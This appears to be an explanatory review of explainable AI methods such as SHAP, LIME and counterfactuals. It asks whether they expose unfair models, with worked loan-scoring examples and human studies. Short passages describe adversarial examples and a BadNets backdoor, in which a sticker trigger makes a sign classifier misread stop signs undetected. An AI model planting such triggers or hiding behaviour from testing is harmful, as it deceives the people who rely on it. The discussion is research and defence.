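# Do explanations of AI models help to detect unfairness, resist adversarial attacks and improve human decisions?

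## What is an explanation of a model, and what was it expected to achieve?

Explainable AI is the part of machine learning research that tries to show people why a model produced a particular output. A model here is a mathematical function whose settings a computer has adjusted to fit data. It takes in a description of a case, such as a loan application or a chest X-ray, and returns a prediction, a score or a piece of text. Many early AI systems consisted of rules that a person could read. A deep neural network has millions of adjustable numbers, often far more, and following its arithmetic step by step doesn't give a person a usable reason for its output. Researchers therefore devised explanation methods, which are procedures that produce an account of why a model gave an output, either for one case or for the model as a whole.

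Interest in such methods grew quickly from about 2017, and a programme at DARPA, the US military's research agency, strongly influenced the field's goals. The programme aimed to let people "understand, appropriately trust, and effectively manage" AI systems, a phrase quoted in the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Barredo Arrieta, Díaz-Rodríguez and colleagues, 2019). Much of the case for explanations has rested on the hope that they expose unfair treatment, reveal tampering and help people make better decisions when a model advises them.

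### Six answers to one refused applicant

Suppose a bank's model scores loan applicants from 0 to 100, and the bank lends to anyone who scores at least 60. A woman who scored 40 has been refused and wants to know why. The explanation she gets depends on the explanation method.

A feature attribution gives each input feature (each item of data about a loan applicant, for example) a number for its contribution to the model's score. An applicant's low income might contribute minus 25, and her clean repayment record plus 15.

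A counterfactual explanation names a change in the input that would have changed the output. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, give the example of a lender that refuses an applicant with an annual income of £30,000 but would have accepted her with £45,000. They look for the smallest sufficient change, though they grant that several different counterfactuals may serve her better than the nearest one, since she can change some facts about herself and not others. They want explanations to help the person affected understand the decision, contest it, or get a different one next time, without requiring the lender to disclose how the model works. The applicant learns one change that would have led to acceptance, but little about the rest of the model.

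The bank could instead show her similar examples, meaning past applicants whose files the model represents in nearly the same way as hers, and what happened to their loans. *The Mythos of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2016) describes finding these examples by recording the activity of the network's inner layers for her case and picking out the earlier cases with the most similar activity.

If the model also takes in a photograph of the house she offers as security, a heat map can colour the parts of the picture that most affect the score. The most common kind, a saliency map, measures how much the output would shift if each pixel changed a little. It holds only for that exact picture, and Lipton warns that moving a single pixel may give a very different map. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) illustrates a more serious problem, which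 is that a heat map shows where the evidence lies but not what the network does with it. The paper prints two heat maps for one photograph of a dog, one showing the evidence that it is a Siberian husky and the other the evidence that it is a transverse flute, and they look essentially the same.

A bank that gives the file to a language model can also get stated reasoning, which is the reasons the model writes before or after its verdict. Lipton discusses a related early method in which one model acts and a second is trained to produce commentary like that of human players. This training rewarded the second model for resembling people's explanations, but didn't ensure that its words reflected what the first model had computed. In a present-day language model, the same network writes both the verdict and the reasons, but experiments are needed to show whether this makes the reasons reflect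 how the model reached its verdict.

Finally, researchers can look for features inside the network: units, or combinations of units, whose activity tracks something a person would recognise. In a credit model one such pattern might respond to signs that the applicant has recently arrived in the country, although no column of the data records it. Lipton mentions an early attempt on an image classifier, in which researchers altered a picture so as to boost chosen units and saw dog faces appear all over it. ("Feature" has two meanings in this literature, an item of input data and a pattern inside the network. Feature attribution concerns the input data.)

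*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) sorts the types of explanation commonly used in decision support by the user's question that each one answers. Attributions answer "why?", counterfactuals answer "how to?" and similar examples answer "what else?". Because they answer such different questions, these types are unlikely to all be equally useful to an auditor, a security engineer and a loan officer.

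### A Shapley value worked by hand

The best-known attributions rest on an idea from game theory. In 1953 Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members: let them join one at a time, note how much the total changes when each arrives, and average over all the orders in which they could have joined. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, treated the features of a case as the team and the model's output as the winnings, and named the resulting attributions SHAP values. For a feature *i* the formula is

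$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

Here *F* is the set of all features, *S* runs over every group of features that leaves out *i*, and *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the features in *S* are known. The fraction is the share of all orders of adding the features in which exactly those in *S* come before *i*.

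Let the bank's model use two features only, with these scores:

| | Clean record | Poor record |
|---|---|---|
| High income | 100 | 40 |
| Low income | 40 | 20 |

If the four combinations are equally common, the expected score for an applicant about whom nothing is known is the average of the four scores, 50. The refused applicant has a low income and a clean record, so her score is 40. The expected score is 30 if only her income is known (the average of 40 and 20), and 70 if only her record is known.

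Two features can join in two orders, each with a weight of one half. Income lowers the expected score by 20 if it joins first (50 to 30) and by 30 if it joins second (70 to 40), so its Shapley value is the mean, −25. Her record raises the expected score by 20 if it joins first (50 to 70) and by 10 if it joins second (30 to 40), so its value is +15. The two values sum to −10, the difference between her score of 40 and the average of 50.

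Lundberg and Lee showed that only one additive attribution, the Shapley value, has three desirable properties. The values add up to the output, a missing feature gets a value of zero, and if a model changes so that a feature contributes more, that feature's value never falls. The theorem assumes that *v*, the model's output when only some features are known, has already been defined. It therefore doesn't prove that the Shapley value is the correct explanation, because someone still has to decide what it means for a feature to be unknown.

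That decision can change the values considerably. Suppose that income and record are correlated among the bank's applicants: 40% have a high income and a clean record, 40% have a low income and a poor record, and each mixed combination accounts for 10%. The average score is now 56. One convention fills in an unknown feature with values from the whole population, regardless of what else is known about the applicant, and gives income −28 and the record +12. Another uses values from applicants who share the known feature, and gives income −40 and the record +24. The model, the applicant and the formula are the same in both cases. Sarpong and Commey (2026) point out in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that the two conventions agree only when the features are statistically independent. Under the second, even a feature that the model never uses can receive a sizeable value, because it is correlated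 with one that the model does use.

With twenty features there are more than a million groups to go through, so in practice software estimates Shapley values from samples or exploits the structure of the model. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced another method, LIME, which makes many altered copies of the case and runs the model on each. It then fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting copies closer to the original more heavily, and gives the weights in that sum as the explanation.

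Methods of this kind often disagree. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six of them on four tasks. The median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 would mean that the features were ranked in the same order. They conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method", and the small example above supports this.

### Faithful and plausible explanations

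An explanation is faithful if it matches what actually produced the output, and plausible if it convinces the person who reads it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, show that an explanation can be plausible without being faithful. They imagine a system that highlights "important" words in a text, but picks random content words when the model's answer is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would be more inclined to believe the answers with highlighted words, and would do better at their task, even though the highlights did not show how the model reached any of its answers. A gain in users' accuracy therefore does not establish faithfulness. Asking people whether an explanation looks right does not establish it either, since anyone able to tell would already understand the model. For Jacovi and Goldberg, the worst case may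 be a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend together with a convincing but false account of how the model arrived at it.

Plausibility may still carry some information about faithfulness. *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations* (2024) used GPT-4o to rate the plausibility of explanations written by language models, and found that the ratings correlated positively with a measure of faithfulness. The sample was small, and the paper recommends caution.

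Rudin argues that an explanation added to a finished model cannot be perfectly faithful, because an explanation that matched the model everywhere would be the model, and nobody would need the original. An explanation that agrees with the model in 90% of cases is wrong in the other 10%, and the reader does not know which cases those are. Even an explanation that agreed with every prediction could misstate how the model makes them. In the American data that Rudin has worked with, age and criminal record correlate with race, so a rule that mentions race could reproduce most predictions of a model that does not use race.

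Rudin's remedy is to use models that are simple enough to read. COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict rearrest, takes in more than 130 factors. Rudin offers a list of three rules about age and past crimes that predicts about equally well. Her case is strongest for tables of meaningful data, such as credit files. It is much weaker for language models, because no readable model has similar ability. Lipton also notes that a weighted sum over enough inputs or a deep enough decision tree can be harder to follow than a compact neural network, so a simple form does not guarantee that a model is readable. Jacovi and Goldberg would hold supposedly readable models to the same tests as everything else. They would also grade faithfulness by degree, for particular tasks and kinds of input, because every method will fail a strict pass-or-fail test somewhere.

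### Measures of unfairness, and two kinds of attack

A protected attribute is a characteristic, such as race or sex, on which the law or ethics forbids unequal treatment. Even after it is deleted from the data, a model's output can still depend on it through a proxy, which is a permitted feature that carries information about it. For example, a postcode can indicate an applicant's race in a city where ethnic groups live apart.

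The parity gap is the difference between two groups in the rate of favourable outcomes. If a bank approves 60% of male loan applicants and 45% of female applicants, the gap is 15 percentage points. A gap of zero is called demographic parity. In *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016) object that a bank could reach parity by choosing carefully among the men and carelessly among the women. They also object that even a perfect predictor of repayment would fail to achieve parity if the groups repaid at different rates. They propose equal opportunity instead, which requires the groups to have equal approval rates among people who would repay.

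An auditor, meaning anyone who checks a model for faults, can estimate both measures from records of decisions, repayments and group membership, without an explanation of the model. An explanation that only hints at a parity gap therefore adds little for an auditor who has those records. But Hardt and colleagues also prove that two situations can produce identical statistics even though the score depends on the protected attribute in different ways, one of which people might accept and the other not. No test that uses only those statistics can tell the two situations apart. If explanations can add something on fairness that the statistics can't, it is probably by showing how a disparity arises.

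An adversarial example is an input that someone has deliberately altered slightly so that a model gets it wrong. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term for images with changes too small to see, and reported that images made to fool one network often fooled others with different layers or different training data. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) observed that a model can give the wrong answer with high confidence. The standard illustration, still used in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations* (2026), is a picture of a panda that looks the same after it is altered, but that the network no longer classifies as a panda.

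A backdoor is behaviour planted in a model during training that appears only when a chosen trigger is present. Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017), in *BadNets*, built a street sign classifier that misidentified stop signs as speed limit signs whenever a particular sticker was on the sign. On the buyer's test images, which do not contain the trigger, such a network performs as well as the best networks without a backdoor, so ordinary testing does not reveal the problem.

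### The three promises

Barredo Arrieta and colleagues make the first two promises explicitly. They write that interpretability "helps ensure impartiality in decision-making" because it allows developers to detect and then correct bias in the training data. They also write that it supports robustness by "highlighting potential adversarial perturbations that could change the prediction". They do not explain the mechanism at that point, but it is easy to infer. For a biased model, an attribution would assign a large number to race or a proxy for it, and a heat map of the doctored stop sign would highlight the sticker.

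Ribeiro and colleagues make the classic case that explanations improve decisions. In their illustration, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. The doctor can use her medical knowledge to judge these reasons and accept or reject the prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues call it "clear" that this puts her in a much better position to decide. They also give a real case. A classifier that sorted newsgroup messages into "Christianity" and "Atheism" was right on 94% of held-out messages, but LIME showed that it relied on words such as "Posting", which came from the message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those belonged to "Atheism". Readers could see from the explanation, but not from the accuracy figure, that the model had learned a quirk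 of the collection.

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) gives a more general argument behind all three, which is that people need explanations when a system's goal is incompletely specified. A bank may want a fair loan classifier but be unable to write down everything it means by "fair", or it may specify protections for some groups and overlook another bias. Nor can an engineer list every situation in which a complex system might fail. More data will not fix this, because the problem itself is incompletely stated. But if an explanation shows the system's reasoning, a person can check it against the part of the goal that nobody managed to formalise. Postcode sorting and aircraft collision avoidance run without explanations, either because mistakes do little harm or because long study and use have given people grounds for trust.

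The argument is a good one, but it holds only if the reasons are faithful, the fault is visible in them, and the person recognises the fault and acts on it. The newsgroup classifier met all these conditions, and any reader could spot its fault. Doshi-Velez and Kim themselves observe that research on fairness and privacy has flourished without needing interpretability where people managed to formalise the goal.

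Lipton objects that the term "interpretability" is vague. He found that people who ask for it may want trust, clues to causes, assurance that a model will hold up in new conditions, useful information for a decision, or fair treatment, and a method that serves one of these aims may not serve another. If trust means only confidence that the model performs well, then demonstrating its accuracy should be enough, without an explanation. He also warns that explanations tuned to satisfy their audience can mislead. University admissions officers have cited "leadership" or "originality" to justify decisions in which journalists and social scientists found racial or gender discrimination, and an algorithm could learn to justify discriminatory decisions in the same way. Deck, Schoeffer and colleagues (2024), in *A Critical Survey on Fairness Benefits of Explainable AI*, still found vagueness in many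 of the fairness claims they collected from 175 articles.

### What evidence each promise needs

Doshi-Velez and Kim distinguish tests with real users on the real task, tests with lay people on a simplified task, and tests without people that score explanations on a formal proxy for quality, such as brevity. Only tests on the real task measure whether explanations deliver the promised benefits, and the proxies are useful only if earlier studies with people have validated them.

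The natural way to test whether explanations help detect unfairness is to mix models known to be unfair with fair ones, then compare how well auditors tell them apart with explanations and with only the decisions and group statistics. A defence against tampering has to catch altered inputs or backdoored models without raising many false alarms, even when the attacker knows the defence and designs the attack around it (an adaptive attack). Studies of decisions should compare people who see a model's recommendation and an explanation with people who see only the recommendation (AI-only support). If the comparison group has no help at all, the explanation gets credit for whatever the recommendation achieved. This matters because Haag's meta-analysis finds only small gains over AI-only support. Such studies should also report separately on cases where the model is wrong, because an explanation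 that makes every recommendation more persuasive will lead people to follow bad advice more often (over-reliance).

Research on explainable AI often makes claims about people, but few studies provide evidence from them. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, searched a large database and found 18,254 papers on explainable AI. Only 253 had titles or abstracts that suggested an evaluation with human participants, and 128 of those, 0.7% of the total, contained one. A keyword search will miss some studies, but Suh and colleagues estimate that even a tenfold undercount would raise the share to only 7%. In many of these evaluations, researchers asked participants little more than whether the explanation seemed explainable to them, which is a question about plausibility.

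## Can an explanation show that a model is unfair?

Small examples show that a model can discriminate even when a protected attribute, such as race or sex, has a feature attribution of zero, and that it can be fair even when the attribution is large. Yet the simplest way to use feature attributions in a fairness audit is to take zero as a sign that the model does not use the protected attribute and a large number as a sign that it discriminates. Deck and colleagues report that some articles even treat a low attribution as a guarantee of demographic parity.

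### Zero attribution with a large gap, and the reverse

Suppose that 100 people from an ethnic majority and 100 from a minority apply for loans in a segregated city. Eighty of the majority applicants live in the north, but only 20 of the minority applicants do. The bank's model receives each applicant's ethnicity and postcode, approves everyone from the north and refuses everyone from the south. It therefore approves 80% of the majority and 20% of the minority, a parity gap of 60 percentage points. Yet changing the ethnicity on an application never changes the decision. If SHAP fills in unknown features from the whole population, it gives ethnicity a value of zero for all 200 applicants and attributes the decisions entirely to postcode, which is a proxy for ethnicity.

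The other convention, which uses values from applicants who share the known features, does give ethnicity some weight here, but it can also miss a gap. *Beyond Demographic Parity* (Mougan, State and colleagues, 2023) gives an example that is easily adapted to lending. Suppose a score depends on a single permitted feature. Half of group A score 40 and half score 60, while half of group B score 30 and half score 70. Both groups average 50, so learning an applicant's group does not change her expected score, and both conventions give group membership zero weight. But if the bank lends to applicants who score 65 or more, it approves half of group B and nobody in group A.

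Conversely, a model can use ethnicity and have no parity gap if it compensates for a disadvantage. Suppose a model gives points for income and adds 20 points for every minority applicant. If the minority's incomes earn exactly 20 points less than the majority's at every percentile, the two groups' scores have the same distribution, and the parity gap is zero wherever the bank sets its threshold. With groups of equal size, the attribution to ethnicity is +10 for each minority applicant and −10 for each majority applicant. An auditor who checked only this attribution would pass the postcode model and fail this one.

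### Dividing a gap among the features

Comparing the attributions of all the features between the groups is more useful. The arithmetic is easiest for a linear score, a weighted sum of the features:

$$f(x) = b + \sum_j w_j x_j$$

While feature *j* is unknown, SHAP fills it in from the whole population, so on average it adds its weight times its mean. Once the feature is known, it adds its weight times the applicant's own value. The expected score therefore changes by the same amount whichever other features are already known, and the Shapley value, which averages these changes, equals that amount:

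$$\phi_j = w_j\,(x_j - \bar{x}_j)$$

Now average these values within group A and within group B, and subtract. The population mean cancels, and adding up the features gives the whole gap in average score:

$$\sum_j \bigl(\bar{\phi}_j^{A} - \bar{\phi}_j^{B}\bigr) = \sum_j w_j\,\bigl(\bar{x}_j^{A} - \bar{x}_j^{B}\bigr) = \bar{f}^{A} - \bar{f}^{B}$$

For example, suppose a bank scores each applicant by starting from 10 points, adding one point for each £1,000 of income and two for each year in the current job, and subtracting two for each missed payment. Suppose also that men average 54 points and women 46.

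| Feature | Weight | Men's mean | Women's mean | Contribution to the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (£1,000s) | 1 | 40 | 32 | +8 |
| Years in current job | 2 | 5 | 3 | +4 |
| Missed payments | −2 | 3 | 1 | −4 |
| Total | | | | +8 |

Sex is not an input to the score. Income and job tenure widen the gap, while missed payments narrow it. If the bank stopped counting missed payments and kept the other weights the same, the gap would grow from 8 points to 12.

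SHAP's *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness* points out that the contributions add up to the gap between the groups' average scores for non-linear models as well, because each applicant's attributions add up to her score minus a constant. If an auditor takes the decision as the output instead, with 1 for approval and 0 for refusal, the contributions add up to the parity gap. In the segregated city, postcode accounts for all 60 points of that gap.

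Begley, Schwedes and colleagues (2020), in *Explainability for fair machine learning*, reach the same decomposition by explaining the gap directly. They multiply the model's output for each person by 1/*p*(0) if the person belongs to group 0 and by −1/*p*(1) if the person belongs to group 1, where *p* is the group's share of the population. The average over everyone is the difference between the group means, and its Shapley values divide that difference among the features. Because the multiplier does not depend on which features are known, it only scales each person's Shapley values. Each feature's share of the gap is therefore the difference between the groups' average SHAP values for that feature, as long as both methods treat unknown features the same way. With other multipliers, the method can explain gaps in error rates, or gaps among people who share a characteristic that the auditor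 considers a legitimate ground for different treatment.

Begley and colleagues tried this on the Adult dataset, US census records used to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. They trained a small neural network, then trained it further with a penalty for any change in output when they switched a person's recorded sex. This removed the network's direct dependence on sex. The new network still gave the same prediction as the old one in more than 98% of cases, and the parity gap between men and women fell only from 0.193 to 0.184. The contribution of sex to the gap dropped to zero, while the contributions of marital status and relationship (which records, for example, whether someone is a husband) went up. The problem in the postcode example therefore also occurs in real data, and the decomposition showed which features now accounted for the gap.

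A cruder method is to disturb a feature and see how the fairness measure changes. Little, Navarro and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Feature Importance Scores via Feature Occlusion and Permutation*, either shuffle one feature's values among the people in the data or delete the feature, then retrain the model and measure the gap again. In simulated data with ten features, two of them correlated with the protected attribute, both versions identified those two. On the Adult data, the deletion version identified "husband" as the feature that widened the gap most. *Explainable AI for Fair Sepsis Mortality Predictive Model* (2024) uses shuffling to find which features account for the difference in fairness between an ordinary model of deaths from sepsis and a fairer version. These methods are weaker when features are correlated. If two features carry the same information about sex, the model can use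 one when the other is gone, and both may look harmless. Little and colleagues note that an auditor who knows about the correlation can shuffle such features together.

The answers also depend on how a method defines a contribution. In *Shapley meets Rawls*, Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026) analysed the same census data with five methods related to the Shapley value and took a majority vote. They found that age and weekly working hours disadvantaged women, but that marital status disadvantaged men. Begley and colleagues had found that marital status was a major source of the gap that disadvantages women. Both may be right, because the studies define contributions differently, but an auditor who ran only one analysis could misunderstand the effect of marital status.

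A model can also have no parity gap even though its attributions differ between the groups, because the differences can cancel out. Mougan and colleagues regard this as a hidden form of unfairness and propose a stricter standard, "equal treatment", which requires the attributions taken together to be statistically independent of the group. To test it, they train a second model to predict each person's group from the attributions and check whether it does better than chance. Any model that meets the standard also has demographic parity, since if the attributions are jointly independent of the group, so is their sum. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proves that parity neither implies nor follows from the independence of each separate attribution, so checking the features one at a time would not be enough. But the standard is very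 demanding. The bank in the table would fail it simply because men's and women's incomes differ, even though it applies the same weights to both.

### Which differences are justified?

The decomposition attributes eight points of the gap to income, but it can't show whether the bank is entitled to use income. Two people could accept the numbers in the table and still disagree about that. One may say that income predicts repayment and is a fair thing to ask about, and the other that women's lower pay is itself the result of discrimination, which the bank is passing on.

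Amri-Jouidel and colleagues describe three families of fairness criteria, which require equal approval rates, equal error rates, or equally reliable predictions across groups. A model cannot in general satisfy all three at once, and they call the choice among them "a matter of ethical values".

Deck and colleagues found that much of the literature makes such choices without acknowledging them. A rule that a model must ignore sex, for instance, assumes that any remaining differences between men and women come from personal choices rather than injustice. In their example of standardised tests for college admission, richer applicants can pay for training and retake the test, so the same score may mean different things in different groups. A model that knows an applicant's group may therefore treat her more fairly than one that doesn't. From the 175 articles they reviewed, they drew seven claims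 about what explanations do for fairness, and they have reservations about every one.

| Claim: explanations ... | Main caveat |
|---|---|
| help to achieve fairness in general | Ideas of fairness conflict. Statistics alone can establish some of them, and a transparent model can still be unfair. |
| let people report on formal measures of fairness | A low attribution to a protected attribute is neither necessary nor sufficient for group fairness, and developers can manipulate attributions. |
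| let people analyse the sources of unfairness | The analysis presupposes a definition of fairness, and causal versions add strong assumptions. |
| let people reduce unfairness | Suppressing a protected attribute can erase patterns that hold for one group only, and so make things worse. |
| inform people's judgement of fairness | An auditor concerned with outcomes may not need them, and misleading ones can conceal a fault. |
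| improve people's perceptions of fairness | An explanation that helps people to see a bias can lower their opinion of the model. |
| help people to apply their own ideas of fairness | Misleading explanations may lead people to accept wrong recommendations or reject right ones. |

Testing the claims about judgement, perception and people's own ideas of fairness requires experiments with people. The claims about reporting, analysing and reducing unfairness depend largely on mathematics. The decomposition supports a modest version of the claim about sources, which is that an auditor who has already chosen a fairness measure can find out which features contribute to the gap.

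### What an attribution implies about a single applicant

The decomposition concerns averages over groups, but an auditor investigating one refused applicant's complaint wants to know whether her score would have been higher with a different income or postcode. Many people read attributions as answers to such questions. They take a positive value to mean that increasing the feature would raise her score, and zero to mean that the feature doesn't affect it.

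Neither reading is reliable. If a score depends only on income, the attribution to income must equal the applicant's score minus the population average. Consider an applicant who earns £30,000 and scores 50 under two models, both of which average 50 over the population. Around £30,000, scores rise with income in the first model and are flat in the second. Income gets an attribution of zero in both, although a raise would help her only under the first. If the first model is then changed to give the very rich higher scores, so that its average rises to 60, her attribution drops to −10, even though scores for incomes near hers haven't changed.

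*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that this problem is general. The theorem covers attribution methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if its attributions add up to the model's output minus the average output over some baseline, such as the training data. It is linear if, when the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function. SHAP and Integrated Gradients, a popular method for neural networks, have both properties. The theorem also assumes that the feature can vary continuously around the case in question, that the baseline includes values farther away, and that the possible models are flexible enough to bend there, as ordinary neural networks are.

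Under these assumptions, take any two ways the model might behave near the applicant, such as rising with income and falling with income. The auditor looks only at the attribution and decides between them. Let the specificity be the chance of a correct verdict on the worst-case model of the rising kind, and the sensitivity the same for the falling kind. Then

$$\text{specificity} + \text{sensitivity} \le 1$$

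Tossing a coin already achieves a sum of 1. The proof works like the income example. However the model behaves near the applicant, one can change its behaviour far away from her to give the attribution any value.

This worst-case result leaves open whether attributions are informative about the models that people actually train, so Bilodeau and colleagues ran experiments on five tabular datasets, including credit approvals, and three image datasets. They trained ten networks on each and tested whether attributions could show if raising a feature would raise the output, and if the output was sensitive to the feature at all. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing in almost every test. LIME and plain gradients (the rate at which the output changes with each feature) sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but no method did on the images. For linear models, all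 the methods are exactly right, so the derivation above holds.

Correlated features can make attributions to single features fail, even for simple functions. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves a separate impossibility result that needs only one group of correlated features, and shows that attributions to whole groups can succeed where attributions to single features fail. This is a reason to examine protected attributes together with their proxies.

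Bilodeau and colleagues recommend the more direct approach of changing the input and running the model again. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a 5% change in a feature can move the output by more than 1%, and suppose the output never changes faster than the feature. Five random trials would then detect such sensitivity more than 90% of the time, without false alarms, according to their formula. The number of runs needed rises steeply with the number of features that have to change together. For ten features it is about 20,000, which is still feasible for a bank's scoring model.

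The theorem applies only to features with more than a few possible values, so it doesn't cover a protected attribute recorded with two values. But an auditor can easily test such an attribute directly, by switching its value and comparing the two outputs. In the segregated city, switching ethnicity would change no decisions, and switching postcode would change every one. With these results and a count of who lives where, the auditor can show how the gap arises and doesn't need an attribution method.

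### A test on hate speech

In *Bridging Fairness and Explainability*, Wang, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) measured how well attributions to words reveal bias in language models. They used five fairly small models to judge whether online comments that mentioned race, gender or religion were toxic. They trained BERT and RoBERTa for the task, and only prompted Llama3.2-3B, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. To measure how biased each prediction was, they replaced the identity words in the comment with those of another group (such as "white" for "black") and recorded how far the predicted probability moved. They then computed attributions with 16 variants of explanation methods, and checked whether predictions with large attributions to identity words were also the biased ones.

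They often were with the best methods. For comments about race, the correlation reached 0.66 on BERT with occlusion, which deletes a word and measures the change in output. The best correlation on Qwen3-4B was 0.32, which accounts for only about a tenth of the variation. SHAP's correlations were 0.21 on BERT and 0.02 on Qwen3-4B. Methods that scored well on standard tests of faithfulness were not reliably better at finding bias. On BERT, the most faithful method reached only 0.40.

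Attributions were still good for separating more biased predictions from less biased ones. Wang and colleagues split 4,000 of Qwen3-4B's predictions into halves by the size of a gradient-based attribution. Swapping the identity words changed the probability by an average of 5.02 percentage points in the half with larger attributions and 0.09 in the other half. Asking Qwen3-4B to judge which predictions were biased worked much less well. It flagged only 86 of the 4,000, and those were less biased than the rest.

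Wang and colleagues conclude that attributions detect biased predictions effectively. The results for the best methods on BERT support this, but they don't show that an auditor needs attributions. Occlusion deletes an identity word and the measure of bias swaps it, which is almost the same thing, so their agreement is unsurprising. Anyone with a list of identity words can do the swap directly, which takes one or two extra runs of the model per comment.

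Wang and colleagues' comparison of models supports this doubt. They tested whether attributions on a validation set could rank versions of a model, some trained or prompted to be less biased, by their fairness on new data. No explanation method consistently did as well as simply measuring the effect of the swap on the validation set. That measurement ranked the prompted versions perfectly, but neither approach predicted gaps in error rates between groups better than chance. Wang and colleagues advise against using attributions to choose between models. They suggest that training a model to be less biased also changes how its attributions behave, which makes attributions hard to compare across models.

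They also had six annotators look at explanations for 48 predictions on comments about race and rate how strongly each prediction seemed to rely on bias. The ratings correlated with the measured bias at 0.43 for the best method, a version of occlusion that shows only the size of each word's effect, and at −0.08 for the worst. For the explanations that annotators found easiest to interpret, the correlation was only 0.12. No one rated the predictions without explanations, so the test can compare explanation methods but can't show that any of them helped.

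### Finding a cause and choosing a repair

Explanations become useful once an auditor has measured a gap, because two banks with the same parity gap may need different remedies. If the gap comes from postcode, and postcode adds little accuracy, the bank can drop it. If the gap comes from missed payments, dropping that feature may lead to more bad loans. For this reason, Little and colleagues score features for accuracy as well as fairness. In the census data, weekly hours widened the gap but were also important for accuracy. In German credit records, loan duration and amount improved accuracy without harming fairness.

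The signs of the contributions also matter. Amri-Jouidel and colleagues imagine a model in which income raises the acceptance rate of both men and women, but men's by more. Reducing the role of income would narrow the gap but lower both rates. If marital status raises men's acceptance rate and lowers women's, reducing its role would narrow the gap and raise women's rate. A bank that looked only at the size of each contribution could not distinguish these two cases.

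Explanations can also show how a repair works. Begley and colleagues corrected their census model until the parity gap nearly vanished, then broke down the remaining gap by feature. Marital status and other features still favoured men, but sex and relationship now offset them almost exactly. The repaired model was using sex to compensate, like the bank that added 20 points. Some people would welcome this and others would object, but they could not have detected it from the approval rates alone.

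Counterfactual explanations can reveal a disparity that approval rates miss. Two groups may have equal approval rates even though refused applicants in one group would need a much larger rise in income to be accepted. Deck and colleagues count this kind of disparity among the neglected aspects of fairness.

Wang and colleagues used attributions to repair models, by penalising them during training for relying on identity words. With Integrated Gradients as the attribution method, this cut the difference between racial groups in BERT's rate of missed toxic comments from 8.9 percentage points to 2.1, while accuracy fell by one point. But the difference in false alarm rates grew from 1.0 to 3.3 points, even though they had selected this version to keep that difference small. Deck and colleagues had warned that, because the language of hate speech varies with the group it targets, a model that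 must disregard the group may get worse at recognising attacks on minorities. A bank or website that makes such a repair therefore has to measure the outcomes for each group again.

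## Do people notice an unfair model when they are shown explanations?

Explanations expose unfairness in practice only if readers recognise the sign of unfair treatment and regard it as wrong. Readers who make decisions with the model's help also have to correct for the unfairness. In experiments, people have often recognised a protected attribute when an explanation named it, but have tended to miss proxies for one. Noticing a problem has not made them better at telling good recommendations from bad ones.

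### A fault that most people could see

An early experiment gave reason for optimism. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The classifier learned to predict "wolf" whenever a picture had snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal looked like. The researchers then showed ten of its predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a machine learning course. Eight predictions were right, and the two mistakes were a husky in snow and a wolf without snow.

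The students first said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world and how they thought it told the animals apart. They then saw the same ten pictures with LIME explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

No comparison group looked at the pictures a second time without explanations, so a few students might have worked out the answer anyway. It is unlikely that 13 would have. But the task was much easier than spotting an unfair loan model. Snow is easy to see in a photograph, and nobody thinks it makes an animal a wolf. In a loan model, the only visible sign of unfairness may be a postcode, and people disagree about which features a bank may use. The students also didn't have to make any decisions with the classifier's help.

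### Recognising unfair treatment

In *Explaining Models*, Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019) asked 160 American crowd workers (people who do small paid tasks online) to judge software that predicted reoffending. They trained one model on raw court records from the Florida county where journalists had investigated COMPAS, and another on the same records after adjusting them to reduce racial bias. Each worker rated how fairly the software had made its prediction in each of six cases, using a seven-point scale. In two of the six, the model trained on raw records would have made the opposite prediction if the defendant had been of a different race.

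Each worker saw one of four types of explanation. Two types described the model as a whole, by giving either the weight of each feature or the reoffending rates of different groups in the training data. The other two explained the prediction for an individual defendant, using either the outcomes of similar past cases or a counterfactual, such as that the prediction would have been different "if Nolan had been 'Caucasian'".

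Workers rated the raw model as less fair than the adjusted one, and rated cases decided by race as less fair than other cases. Explanations of individual cases exposed this difference between cases better than descriptions of the whole model did, although the statistical evidence was clear only for counterfactuals compared with feature weights. Ratings also depended on what workers already believed. The third who thought it was fair to use race to predict crime, or were neutral about it, did not rate the raw model as less fair than the adjusted one. Only workers who already objected to using race gave lower ratings when they learned that race had decided a case.

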